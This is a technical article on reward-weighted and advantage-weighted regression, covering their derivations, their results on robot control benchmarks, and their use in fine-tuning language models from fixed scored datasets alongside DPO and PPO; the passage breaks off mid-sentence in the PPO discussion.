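# Reward-weighted regression: what its record in robotics implies for aligning language models from fixed datasets

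## Learning from a fixed set of scored behaviour

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is a method for training a decision-making program from recordings of past behaviour. The program learns to imitate the recordings, giving more weight to those that earned higher rewards. The method appeared in robot control in 2007 and became a standard tool for learning from fixed datasets. Developers now also use it to fine-tune language models on responses scored for quality.

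A robot arm might be trained to pick up cups using a log of a few thousand past attempts. Each entry holds the camera images, the joint angles, the motor commands and a final score, which is 1 if the arm lifted the cup and 0 if it did not. A language model might likewise be trained to answer users' requests using a log of prompts, responses and a score for each response. The scores come from a reward model, which developers have trained to predict human judgements. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) built a log of scored responses with about 100,000 samples and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters, by reward-weighted regression (RWR) among other methods. For both the robot arm and the language model, the aim is a program that behaves better than whatever produced the logged behaviour.

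### Policies, rewards and advantages

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. For the arm, the situation is what the sensors report and the action is a motor command. A language model is a policy too. Given a prompt $x$, it produces a response $y$ one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities:

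$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An action can be either a single token or the entire response, and *CPGD* (2025) sets out both formulations. Treating the entire response as one action is simpler and suits a log with one score per response.

The behaviour policy is whatever produced the log. For a robot arm, it may be a person with a joystick on some days and an old controller on others. In the data of Hu and colleagues, it was a mixture of human writers and language models, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Often nobody can write down the probabilities of such a mixture, and the log is the only record of it.

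A reward is a number that rates an outcome. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, $G_t = \sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training systems for language models set $\gamma$ to 1, and that the reward typically arrives once, at the end of the response. The return is therefore usually just the response's score.

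The value $V(s)$ of a situation is the average return that a policy earns from there, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the recorded operator lifts a cup lying on its side in 50% of all attempts, but in 80% of those that begin by turning the gripper. The value is then 0.5, and turning the gripper has an advantage of 0.3. If the logged responses to a prompt average 2.0, a response that scores 1.5 has an advantage of −0.5, even though 1.5 might be an excellent score on a harder prompt. Unless stated otherwise, values and advantages here refer to the behaviour policy.

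One more quantity tells how far a new policy $\pi$ has moved from an old one $\mu$. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

in units called nats, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the old policy gave a certain response one time in ten and the new one always gives it, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the new policy ever does something that the old one never did, the divergence is infinite.

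### How language models learn from human judgements

A language model first learns to predict the next token on a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to raise $\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the log probability of each response, weighting all responses equally. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this for OpenAI's InstructGPT with about 13,000 prompts. Weighted regression, the family that includes RWR, keeps the same objective but multiplies each response's term by a weight that rises with its reward or advantage.

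People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so the next step uses comparisons. Labelers at OpenAI ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model $r$ then learns to score the preferred response $y_w$ above the rejected response $y_l$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores amounts to a prediction that a labeler would prefer the higher one 73% of the time.

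Two properties of these scores matter for any method that uses them as weights. First, the loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt therefore does not change the fit. This means comparisons alone do not show whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. Second, the scores are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group with about 70% accuracy.

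Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does without a separate reward model. It starts from a common goal: maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. Under the policy that is best for this goal, the reward of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this expression into the reward model's loss and the prompt term cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

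$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs pairs, but weighted regression can directly use single responses with a simple rating such as a thumbs-up, which Yang and colleagues point out are more abundant.

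### Why train on a fixed log

In offline learning, a policy trains only on a fixed dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset that is collected once and a policy that acts in the world only after training has finished. In on-policy learning, the current policy acts, training uses the results for a few updates and then discards them, and the cycle repeats. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a range between the two, defined by the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online if that model is refreshed after every update and offline if it is never refreshed, even if the responses came from the initial version of the model being trained.

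The reasons to train robots offline are physical. Every attempt takes time, uses energy and equipment, and often needs a person to put objects back in place. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue. *WorldSample* (2026) identifies the resources needed for physical trial and error as the fundamental bottleneck for reinforcement learning on real robots. On-policy learning does happen on real robots, but it can take many hours of robot time. Gao and colleagues describe a comparison that gave each method four hours on sixteen two-armed robots, about 60 robot-hours. Levine and colleagues grant that live practice may be quite feasible for a single skill, but a cooking robot needs many skills in many kitchens, and a log lets it reuse old experience for each new one.

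The case for offline training is weaker for language models than for robots, and it rests mostly on saving computing resources. A language model can generate a new response without acting in the physical world. Yang and colleagues say this sampling takes relatively few resources, and they find that reinforcement learning for language models is now overwhelmingly on-policy. Still, Hu and colleagues needed twelve eight-GPU machines to keep four models working together for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used on-policy algorithm. Their offline methods ran on four machines and used around 9% of the computing resources.

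Human labels are harder to obtain than computing time. A reward model can score any number of new responses, but it is trained on comparisons made by people, and its scores are reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data. A developer who keeps generating new text is therefore still relying on a fixed set of human judgements, and still faces some of the problems of offline learning.

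### What the log leaves out

The basic difficulty is that a log records only what somebody tried. If no operator ever lifted a cup by its handle, the log contains no evidence of whether that works. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the strict form of this limit: if the behaviour policy never visits a situation that the best policy would reach, no algorithm can reliably improve on the behaviour policy there.

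A policy that only repeats the behaviour in the log cannot improve on it. To do better, the learner must act differently, which means answering what Levine and colleagues call "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the arm had done something else. The further the new policy departs from the old one, the fewer recordings are relevant to these questions. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists it as a key challenge of offline learning.

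Learning from a fixed log is harder for long tasks, because one slip can take a robot arm into a position that the log does not contain, where it is more likely to slip again. Levine and colleagues reproduce a result about a learner with unusually good data, which give the correct action for every recorded situation. If the learner still errs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations it knows, the best general upper bound on its number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows with $H^2\varepsilon$. If it could instead practise and receive the correct action in the situations it actually reaches, the bound would grow with $H\varepsilon$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 10 mistakes and $H\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

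### How text generation differs from robot control

All of this applies in principle to any policy that learns from a log, but how much it matters in practice may depend on three differences between the robot arm and the language model.

A motor command is a list of real numbers, such as a torque for each joint. Exact commands hardly ever recur in a log, but nearby commands usually have nearly the same effect, so a policy can interpolate between them. Interpolating can also fail, since a movement halfway between a grasp from the left and a grasp from the right may hit the cup. A language model picks from a finite list of tokens (128,000 in Meta's Llama 3) and gives each an explicit probability. Nothing lies halfway between two tokens, and replacing "now" with "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Although the list is finite, a vocabulary of that size still allows more than $10^{510}$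 possible responses of 100 tokens.

The second difference is that an action's result is uncertain in robotics but known exactly in text. The same motor command can have different results, because a camera image leaves a cup's weight and friction uncertain. For text generation, *From r to Q* (2024) defines the next state as the old text with the chosen token added at the end. All the randomness is then in the policy, which Yang and colleagues call a key difference from typical reinforcement learning. A clumsy grasp can succeed by luck and be logged with a score of 1. Luck of this kind cannot affect a response while the model is writing it, although the reward model may still misjudge the response. Developers can also return to any point in a response by feeding in the text so far, whereas a robot cannot return to the moment before it spilled a cup. The next state is no longer certain when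 a user replies or a search tool returns a result, because that text comes from outside the model.

Policies also differ in what they can do before training on the log begins. In the classic robot experiments, the policy was a small network that started from scratch and learned everything from the log. Hu and colleagues started with a model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Such a model gives reasonable probability to many good responses that no log contains, and Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting desired behaviour from knowledge and abilities the model already has. Gaps in the log ought to do less damage to such a policy, but training can also weaken its existing abilities. Ouyang and colleagues saw their model get worse on several public language benchmarks during reinforcement learning.

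These contrasts are becoming less sharp. Some robots now run on large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into actions, and some of these models represent motor commands as discrete tokens. Gao and colleagues cite one such model, OpenVLA, which adapted to new tasks on a robot arm with 10 to 150 demonstrations. A modern robot can thus have more in common with a language model than with the robots on which researchers first tried RWR.

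Most of what researchers know about the weaknesses of weighted regression comes from small policies tested on simulated or real robots. For instance, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that it often fails to make full use of the available value estimates on simulated robot tasks. Whether developers should expect the same weaknesses in language models may depend on what causes them. Weaknesses caused by unpredictable physics may disappear in text, but those caused by the way the weights enter the loss probably will not. The effect of gaps in the data could depend on how much pretraining has already filled them.

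## How reward-weighted regression works and how it fared on robots

Researchers have derived weighted regression in two ways. The first, from 2007, treats rewards like probabilities and uses a statistical procedure to make high rewards more likely. The second, from 2019, looks for the largest improvement on the behaviour policy within a limit on the KL divergence. Both lead to the same training rule, which is to imitate the recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with the reward or the advantage. The rule worked on the first robot arms it was tried on but did poorly once researchers combined it with neural networks. A redesign in 2019 made it competitive again, but it mostly lost to a rival method in a large comparison in 2024.

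### A robot arm with joints to spare

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted a robot arm to move its hand along a given path. The path specifies the hand's position, but the motors need a torque for each joint. An arm with seven joints has more than the task requires, so infinitely many combinations of torques move the hand the same way. A good controller picks a combination that requires little effort, such as the one with the smallest squared torques.

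The standard solution calculates the torques from a physical model of the arm. Small errors in that model are hard to avoid and can make the whole system unstable. Peters and Schaal (2008), in *Learning to Control in Operational Space*, note that the usual models leave out the effects of hydraulic hoses, bundles of cable and complex friction. They instead learned the torques from the arm's own movements. They considered gradient methods too slow for learning on a running robot, and they feared that random search would produce movements unfit for a physical machine.

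In this immediate-reward problem, each command receives its own rating right away, and the method does not account for later consequences. Generating a response with a language model has the same structure if the entire response counts as one action.

### The first derivation: rewards as probabilities

Reward-weighted regression started from *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997), which showed that an older learning rule of Hinton's is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure for fitting statistical models with hidden variables. This let Dayan and Hinton prove that, under certain conditions, each update increases the average return even if it changes the policy's parameters a great deal. Gradient methods generally guarantee improvement only for small steps.

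To use EM, the rewards must be positive, like probabilities. Peters and Schaal therefore pass each reward $r_i$ through a positive function $u$. For $n$ recorded situations and actions, the policy with parameters $\theta$ should then maximise

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\, u(r_i)$$

The logarithm of this sum is hard to maximise directly. The derivation introduces a set of positive numbers $q_i$ that add up to 1 and uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

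$$\log J(\theta) = \log \sum_i q_i\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\, u(r_i)}{q_i} \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\, u(r_i)}{q_i}$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on $\log J$, and the algorithm raises it in two alternating steps. The E-step keeps the current policy $\theta_k$ fixed and chooses the $q_i$ that make the bound as high as possible:

$$q_i = \frac{\pi_{\theta_k}(a_i \mid s_i)\, u(r_i)}{\sum_j \pi_{\theta_k}(a_j \mid s_j)\, u(r_j)}$$

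With these values every fraction inside the logarithm is the same, and the bound is exactly equal to $\log J(\theta_k)$. The M-step then keeps the $q_i$ fixed and changes the policy. Only one part of the bound depends on the policy, so this step amounts to

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i q_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The bound equals $\log J$ at the old parameters and never exceeds it, so any change from there that raises the bound raises $\log J$ by at least as much. The M-step is ordinary supervised learning with the weights $q_i$.

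In practice the weights are simpler than in the E-step formula. If the recorded actions come from the current policy, more probable actions already appear more often in the data, so there is no need to multiply by their probability again. Each example's weight is then its share of the total transformed reward, $u(r_i) / \sum_j u(r_j)$.

This simplification shows that Peters and Schaal designed the method for on-policy learning. In 2007 they treated offline learning, now a common use of the method, as a side issue. They proposed learning from a fixed log only as a way to prepare an initial policy, with importance sampling to correct for the difference between the policy that produced the data and the one in training.

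For the arm, the policy was a linear function of features of the situation, $\phi(s)^\top \theta$, plus normally distributed noise for exploration. The log probability of a command under such a policy is, up to constants, minus its squared distance from the policy's average command. The M-step then has an exact solution, the formula for weighted least squares:

$$\theta_{k+1} = (\Phi^\top W \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top W Y$$

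Here $\Phi$ contains the features of the recorded situations, $Y$ contains the recorded commands, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. The update needs no step size. The weighted squared error of the fit also sets the new noise level, so the robot explores less when its best commands lie close to the fit.

Peters and Schaal set $u$ to $u_\tau(r) = \tau \exp(-\tau r)$, for positive $r$. It falls as $r$ rises, so $r$ must be read as a cost, even though they call it a reward. The 2008 version removes the ambiguity by using the exponential to turn a cost into a reward. If the reward is minus the cost and $\beta = 1/\tau$, the weight is $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, the form of RWR that later researchers use. Peters and Schaal also re-estimated $\tau$ after every round.

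Suppose the arm has tried torques of 1, 2 and 6 in the same situation, at costs of 1, 0 and 3. With $\tau = 1$, the normalised weights are about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. Weighted regression learns a torque of about 1.9, close to the lowest-cost torque of 2, whereas unweighted imitation would learn the average, 3.

### What the first arms learned

Averages of this kind can go wrong on a real arm, because two sets of torques may each produce the right hand movement from very different joint positions, while their average produces a different movement. Peters and Schaal divided the possible joint positions and velocities into small regions and trained a separate linear controller in each, since the average of several correct commands within a region is still correct.

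This created another difficulty, because the controller blends the outputs of neighbouring regions, and each region could learn a different one of the infinitely many solutions. The weights solved this by steering every region toward the same kind of solution, the one with the highest reward.

Peters and Schaal also did not have to sort the recorded commands into successes and failures. They measured the hand acceleration that each command produced and treated it as the intended one. Every command was therefore correct for some target acceleration, and the weights only had to favor commands that used less effort. Logged language model responses are harder to use this way because many of them may be bad answers to their prompts.

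The first tests used two simulated arms, a planar one with three joints and a model of the seven-joint SARCOS Master arm. Learning began with random movements because it would otherwise have been slow. In the 2008 account, a controller that Peters and Schaal had deliberately tuned badly moved the arm through 60 arbitrary positions in one-second movements. The learned policy then took over, and training continued on that policy's commands with some noise added.

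Both arms learned to trace a figure of eight with high accuracy. The three-joint arm needed about 2 hours of real-time training, and its torques were almost identical to the calculated optimum. The seven-joint arm trained for about 6 hours and followed the path nearly as well, though its torques were further from the optimum. The 2008 article reports only 60 minutes of training for the seven-joint arm, with a setup optimised for it.

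Peters and Schaal also tested the method on a physical seven-joint Mitsubishi PA-10 arm, using joint velocities as commands instead of torques. They first trained only the models that predict how the hand moves, using small movements around a resting position. The controllers then learned while the arm was already tracing its figure of eight, with a little noise added for exploration. The arm followed the path about as well as it did under the calculated controller.

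These results show that RWR can learn a real control task quickly, but not how it ranks among learning methods, because the benchmark was the calculated controller. The policies were also small linear functions that could be fitted exactly in every round, very different from the neural networks that researchers later trained with the same weights.

### The second derivation: improvement within a limit

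Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, reached nearly the same rule from a different question: how much can a new policy $\pi$ improve on the behaviour policy $\mu$? If $J$ now stands for a policy's average return, the improvement is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]$$

where $d_\pi$ describes how often the new policy visits each situation. A policy does better than $\mu$ if its actions have a positive advantage on average, in the situations that it reaches itself.

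A log does not show which situations a new policy would reach. Peng and colleagues replace $d_\pi$ with $d_\mu$, the distribution of situations in the data. This is a good approximation as long as the two policies behave alike, so they add a limit on the KL divergence:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \mu(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

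When a language model answers single prompts and each response is treated as one action, the replacement introduces no error, because the situations are the prompts and the policy does not influence which prompts users send. Each action a robot takes, by contrast, affects the situations it faces next.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. Each nat of divergence costs $\beta$, and a tighter limit means a higher price. Setting the derivative with respect to each action's probability to zero gives

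$$A(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} = \text{a constant for each situation}$$

and solving for the policy gives the target:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(s)}$$

The target policy multiplies each action's probability under the behaviour policy $\mu$ by an exponential factor, and $Z(s)$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. DPO relies on the same relation between reward and policy, with a reference model in place of $\mu$.

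The target is only a formula at this point, and a network still has to learn it. Peng and colleagues minimise the KL divergence from the target to the network's policy. Apart from a constant, this divergence is minus the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over actions from the target. An average over the target is the same as a weighted average over the behaviour policy, which the log can supply:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{log}}\Big[\exp\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big) \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

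This is advantage-weighted regression (AWR). The formula no longer contains the behaviour policy's probabilities, because the frequency of each action in the log stands in for them. AWR can therefore learn from data logged by a mixture of human operators and old controllers whose action probabilities nobody knows.

The last step also drops $Z(s)$. This leaves the best policy for each individual situation unchanged, but it changes how much each situation counts when one network has to fit them all.

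### An example with three actions

Suppose a log covers one situation and three actions. The behaviour policy chose action A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the actions' rewards are 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The policy's average reward is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
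| Weight at β = 1 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 4.48 | |
| New probability at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Weight at β = 0.5 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 20.09 | |
| New probability at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 |

At $\beta = 1$, C's share times its weight is 0.45. Dividing this by the total for all three actions, 1.31, gives C a new probability of 0.34. The average reward rises from 0.5 to about 1.06, although the policy still chooses the worthless action A more than a quarter of the time. Halving $\beta$ raises the average to about 1.59.

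Each further gain in reward requires a larger move away from the data. The policy's KL divergence from the behaviour policy is 0.30 nats at $\beta = 1$ and 1.06 nats at $\beta = 0.5$. A policy that always chose C would earn a reward of 2, with a divergence of 2.30 nats.

RWR would give the same new probabilities here. Its weights use the rewards themselves, so each is larger than AWR's by the same factor, and that factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. RWR and AWR give different results only when one network learns from many situations.

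Now add a fourth action, D, which would earn a reward of 5 but does not occur in the log. Its share of the log is zero, so its weighted share is also zero, and the target policy never chooses it at any temperature. No term in the training objective includes D. A neural network may still give D some probability, but the logged rewards would not be the reason.

Fresh data from the target policy would not help with D either, but it would help with C. Repeating the update at $\beta = 1$ on data from the improved policy multiplies the exponential factors together, and the average reward again reaches 1.59. Peters and Schaal's robot arms could learn in repeated rounds like this, but an offline policy has to make its whole improvement from one dataset.

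### Advantage-weighted regression on simulated robots

In 2019, Peng and colleagues noted that earlier studies had not found RWR effective with neural networks, and they found the same in their own tests. They developed AWR to try to fix this problem while keeping RWR's simplicity.

In its main experiments, AWR ran online, collecting new data as it trained. In each round, the current policy acted for about 2,000 steps, which were added to a store of the 50,000 most recent steps. One network then learned to predict the return from each situation, which supplies the baseline $V(s)$. A second network, the policy, learned to imitate the stored actions with weights $\exp(A/\beta)$. The data therefore came from the policies of roughly the last 25 rounds, while standard RWR uses data from only the latest policy.

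The test tasks came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control problems such as making a two-legged figure walk or landing a spacecraft. The comparison methods were PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong method that also reuses old data. The returns below are averages over five training runs.

| Task | RWR | AWR | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 5,067 | 1,161 | 5,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 4,920 | 9,297 |
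| Hopper | 605 | 3,405 | 1,391 | 2,769 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 695 | 8,048 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 229 | 121 | not tested |
| Walker2d | 406 | 5,813 | 2,617 | 5,805 |

AWR beat RWR on every task, usually by a wide margin, and came close to SAC on most of them. Peng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and found that the store of old data and the baseline mattered most. A store of only 5,000 steps made training unstable, which they think may be due to overfitting. A very large store made training steadier but slower, because the policy had to stay close to older behaviour.

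RWR did better than PPO on LunarLander, the only task in the table that, like text generation, has a finite list of actions. One game with five runs is little evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that RWR's poor results with continuous actions apply to tokens.

Results were also mixed on a second set of tasks, in which simulated characters had to copy recorded movements, with scores scaled between 0 and 1. On a humanoid's cartwheel, RWR scored 0.03 and AWR 0.78, but on a dog's trot, both scored 0.86. Peng and colleagues suggest that the humanoid's acrobatic movements were harder to learn than the dog's ordinary walking and running.

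AWR also needs a lot of data. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) compared it with SAC in *Q-Value Weighted Regression*. With 100,000 steps of experience on HalfCheetah, AWR's return was about zero and SAC's was 5,492. With a million steps, AWR reached 2,506 and SAC 10,433. They attribute AWR's poor results to situations that occur only once in the data, where AWR copies the recorded action whatever its weight.

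In the test most relevant to learning from fixed datasets, Peng and colleagues had AWR learn without collecting new data. They trained policies with SAC on several Gym tasks, recorded a million steps from each, and replaced AWR's usual replay buffer with these recordings, leaving the method otherwise unchanged. The resulting policies performed as well as the recorded ones or better, and about as well as those from two more complicated methods designed for offline learning.

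PPO did badly on the same recordings, and SAC and similar methods, which learn a value for every action, often did worse than plain imitation. Their policies can come to favour actions that are missing from the data, where the estimated values may be far too high. AWR largely avoids this error because it trains the policy only on recorded actions. But the test was fairly easy, since the recordings came from policies that were already well trained, and imitation alone can work well when most of the examples are good.

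### Relatives that estimate the value of each action

AWR calculates an advantage mainly from what happened after the recorded action, so a good action counts as bad if the robot later dropped the cup for some other reason. Several later methods keep the weighted imitation but learn $Q(s,a)$, the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, which can combine evidence from many attempts.

Kozakowski and colleagues describe AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) as AWR with such a learned $Q$. Critic-regularized regression also predicts the whole distribution of returns, and it allows weighting functions other than the exponential. Kozakowski and colleagues' own method, Q-value weighted regression, also considers several possible actions for each recorded situation. On datasets of 50 recorded attempts from varied policies, it did as well as AWR or better.

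Implicit Q-learning (IQL) changes the baseline. Its value function estimates the return of the better recorded actions instead of the average return, because training penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If half the recorded actions in a situation lead to a return of 0 and half to a return of 1, an ordinary baseline is 0.5. When underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the value rises to 0.9. IQL never has to evaluate an action that is missing from the data, and it usually obtains its final policy by AWR.

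All these methods therefore depend on how good the value estimates are and how well weighted regression turns them into a policy. Researchers had mostly tried to improve the estimates.

### Weighted regression against a policy gradient

Park and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They trained a value function, fixed it, and then derived a policy from it with each of three methods, so any difference in the results must come from how each method used the values. They also varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy independently, to see which of the two limited performance.

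The first method was AWR. The second, a behaviour-constrained policy gradient called DDPG+BC, maximises

$$Q\big(s, \bar a_\pi(s)\big) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\bar a_\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action and $a$ is the recorded one. The value function is a neural network, so it is possible to calculate which small change in a motor command would increase the predicted return. The first term moves the policy in that direction, and the second holds it near the recorded behaviour. The third method trains a policy by plain imitation, draws several actions from it and carries out the one with the highest predicted value.

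The study covered eight simulated tasks with two ways of learning values for each, or 16 settings. Park and colleagues did 15,488 training runs, eight for every combination, and tuned each method separately for each amount of data. The scores below are averages with values from IQL, and they are comparable only within a row because the scales differ from task to task.

| Task | AWR | Policy gradient | Sampling |
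|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze, many goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Ant robot in a maze, one goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Walker, data from exploratory policies (exorl-walker) | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, data from exploratory policies | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Hopper, data from a partly trained policy | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Walker, data from a partly trained policy | 73 | 81 | 68 |
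| Moving objects with an arm, from camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The policy gradient did better than AWR or about as well in 15 of the 16 settings, all except the one in the last row of the table. Park and colleagues conclude that practitioners should not use AWR for this purpose at all.

The gap varied greatly with the data. On exorl-walker, where an exploring policy had collected a wide range of mostly poor behaviour, AWR scored about half as much as the policy gradient. The gap was never more than 8 points on the kitchen tasks, the hopper and the walker with data from a partly trained policy, where the recorded behaviour was already fairly competent. Developers who fine-tune a language model on responses from a capable model are closer to this second case.

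More data for the value function also helped AWR less than it helped the policy gradient. On the maze with many goals, AWR's results depended mainly on how much data was used to train the policy, regardless of the temperature. With the policy gradient, a better value function could make up for a small amount of policy data.

*Guided Flow Policy* (2025) still lists the behaviour-constrained policy gradient as the best-performing option in standard offline learning. *DeFlow* (2026) first learns a model of the recorded behaviour, then uses the value function's gradients only to make a small correction to the model's actions. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses weighted regression to train the final policy, but on improved versions of the recorded actions.

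Park and colleagues suggest three reasons for AWR's weaker results. Its policies stay within the range of the recorded actions, and a few examples with very large weights can dominate training. Every weight is also positive, so training can make even bad actions more likely.

Their comparison covers only continuous actions, and they warn that the advice may not apply directly to discrete ones. The policy gradient depends on small changes to a motor command, and a token cannot change by a small amount. Drawing several candidates and keeping the best works for both text and motor commands. This method scored higher than AWR in 9 of the 16 settings and lower in 6, so weighted regression came much closer to matching the alternative that is easiest to use with a language model.

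## The same method applied to language models

Weighted regression needs a log of behaviour and a score for each entry, and language model developers often have both. Adapting the method to text takes only a few changes, but the results have been mixed. In an early test at NVIDIA, reward-weighted regression (RWR) left a model worse than the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, while later variants matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO). The studies differed in where the responses came from and how strongly the weights favoured the best ones, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

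### From motor commands to responses

The prompt $x$ takes the place of the situation, the whole response $y$ is the action, and the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The RWR loss for one response is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RWR}} = -\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reward model scores every response once, before training, and the rest of the SFT code can stay as it is.

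Suppose the log contains three responses to a prompt, with scores of 2, 0 and −2. At $\beta = 1$ their weights are 7.39, 1 and 0.14. The best response has 55 times as much influence on training as the worst, but training still pulls the model slightly toward the worst one.

Every token in a response gets the same weight, so a false sentence in an otherwise excellent answer counts as much as the sentences around it. Developers can instead treat each token as an action, as Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) do in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. AWR then needs an estimate of the advantage at every token, but the reward model scores only the finished response. Developers can also use larger units. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) weights every turn of a conversation by the reward of the whole conversation.

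Many developers use the simpler method of discarding poor responses and running SFT on the rest. This is also weighted regression, with a weight of 1 for responses that score above a threshold and 0 for all others. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats SFT, filtering and reward-weighted imitation as special cases of one objective.

When the reward is pass or fail, as it is for maths problems with a known answer, a correct solution (reward 1) has $e^{1/\beta}$ times the weight of an incorrect one (reward 0). This ratio is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, where exponential weighting comes close to filtering out the incorrect solutions.

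### One target, several losses

RWR, DPO and PPO look like very different algorithms, but in theory they can all lead to the same policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has the same goal as DPO, a high reward with a small KL divergence from a reference model. The best policy for this goal is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

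In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) credit this formula to the robotics papers that introduced RWR and AWR. It is the AWR target with the reference model in place of the behaviour policy. The formula uses rewards where AWR uses advantages, but this does not change the target.

PPO approaches the target with responses from the policy it is training. For any policy $\pi$,

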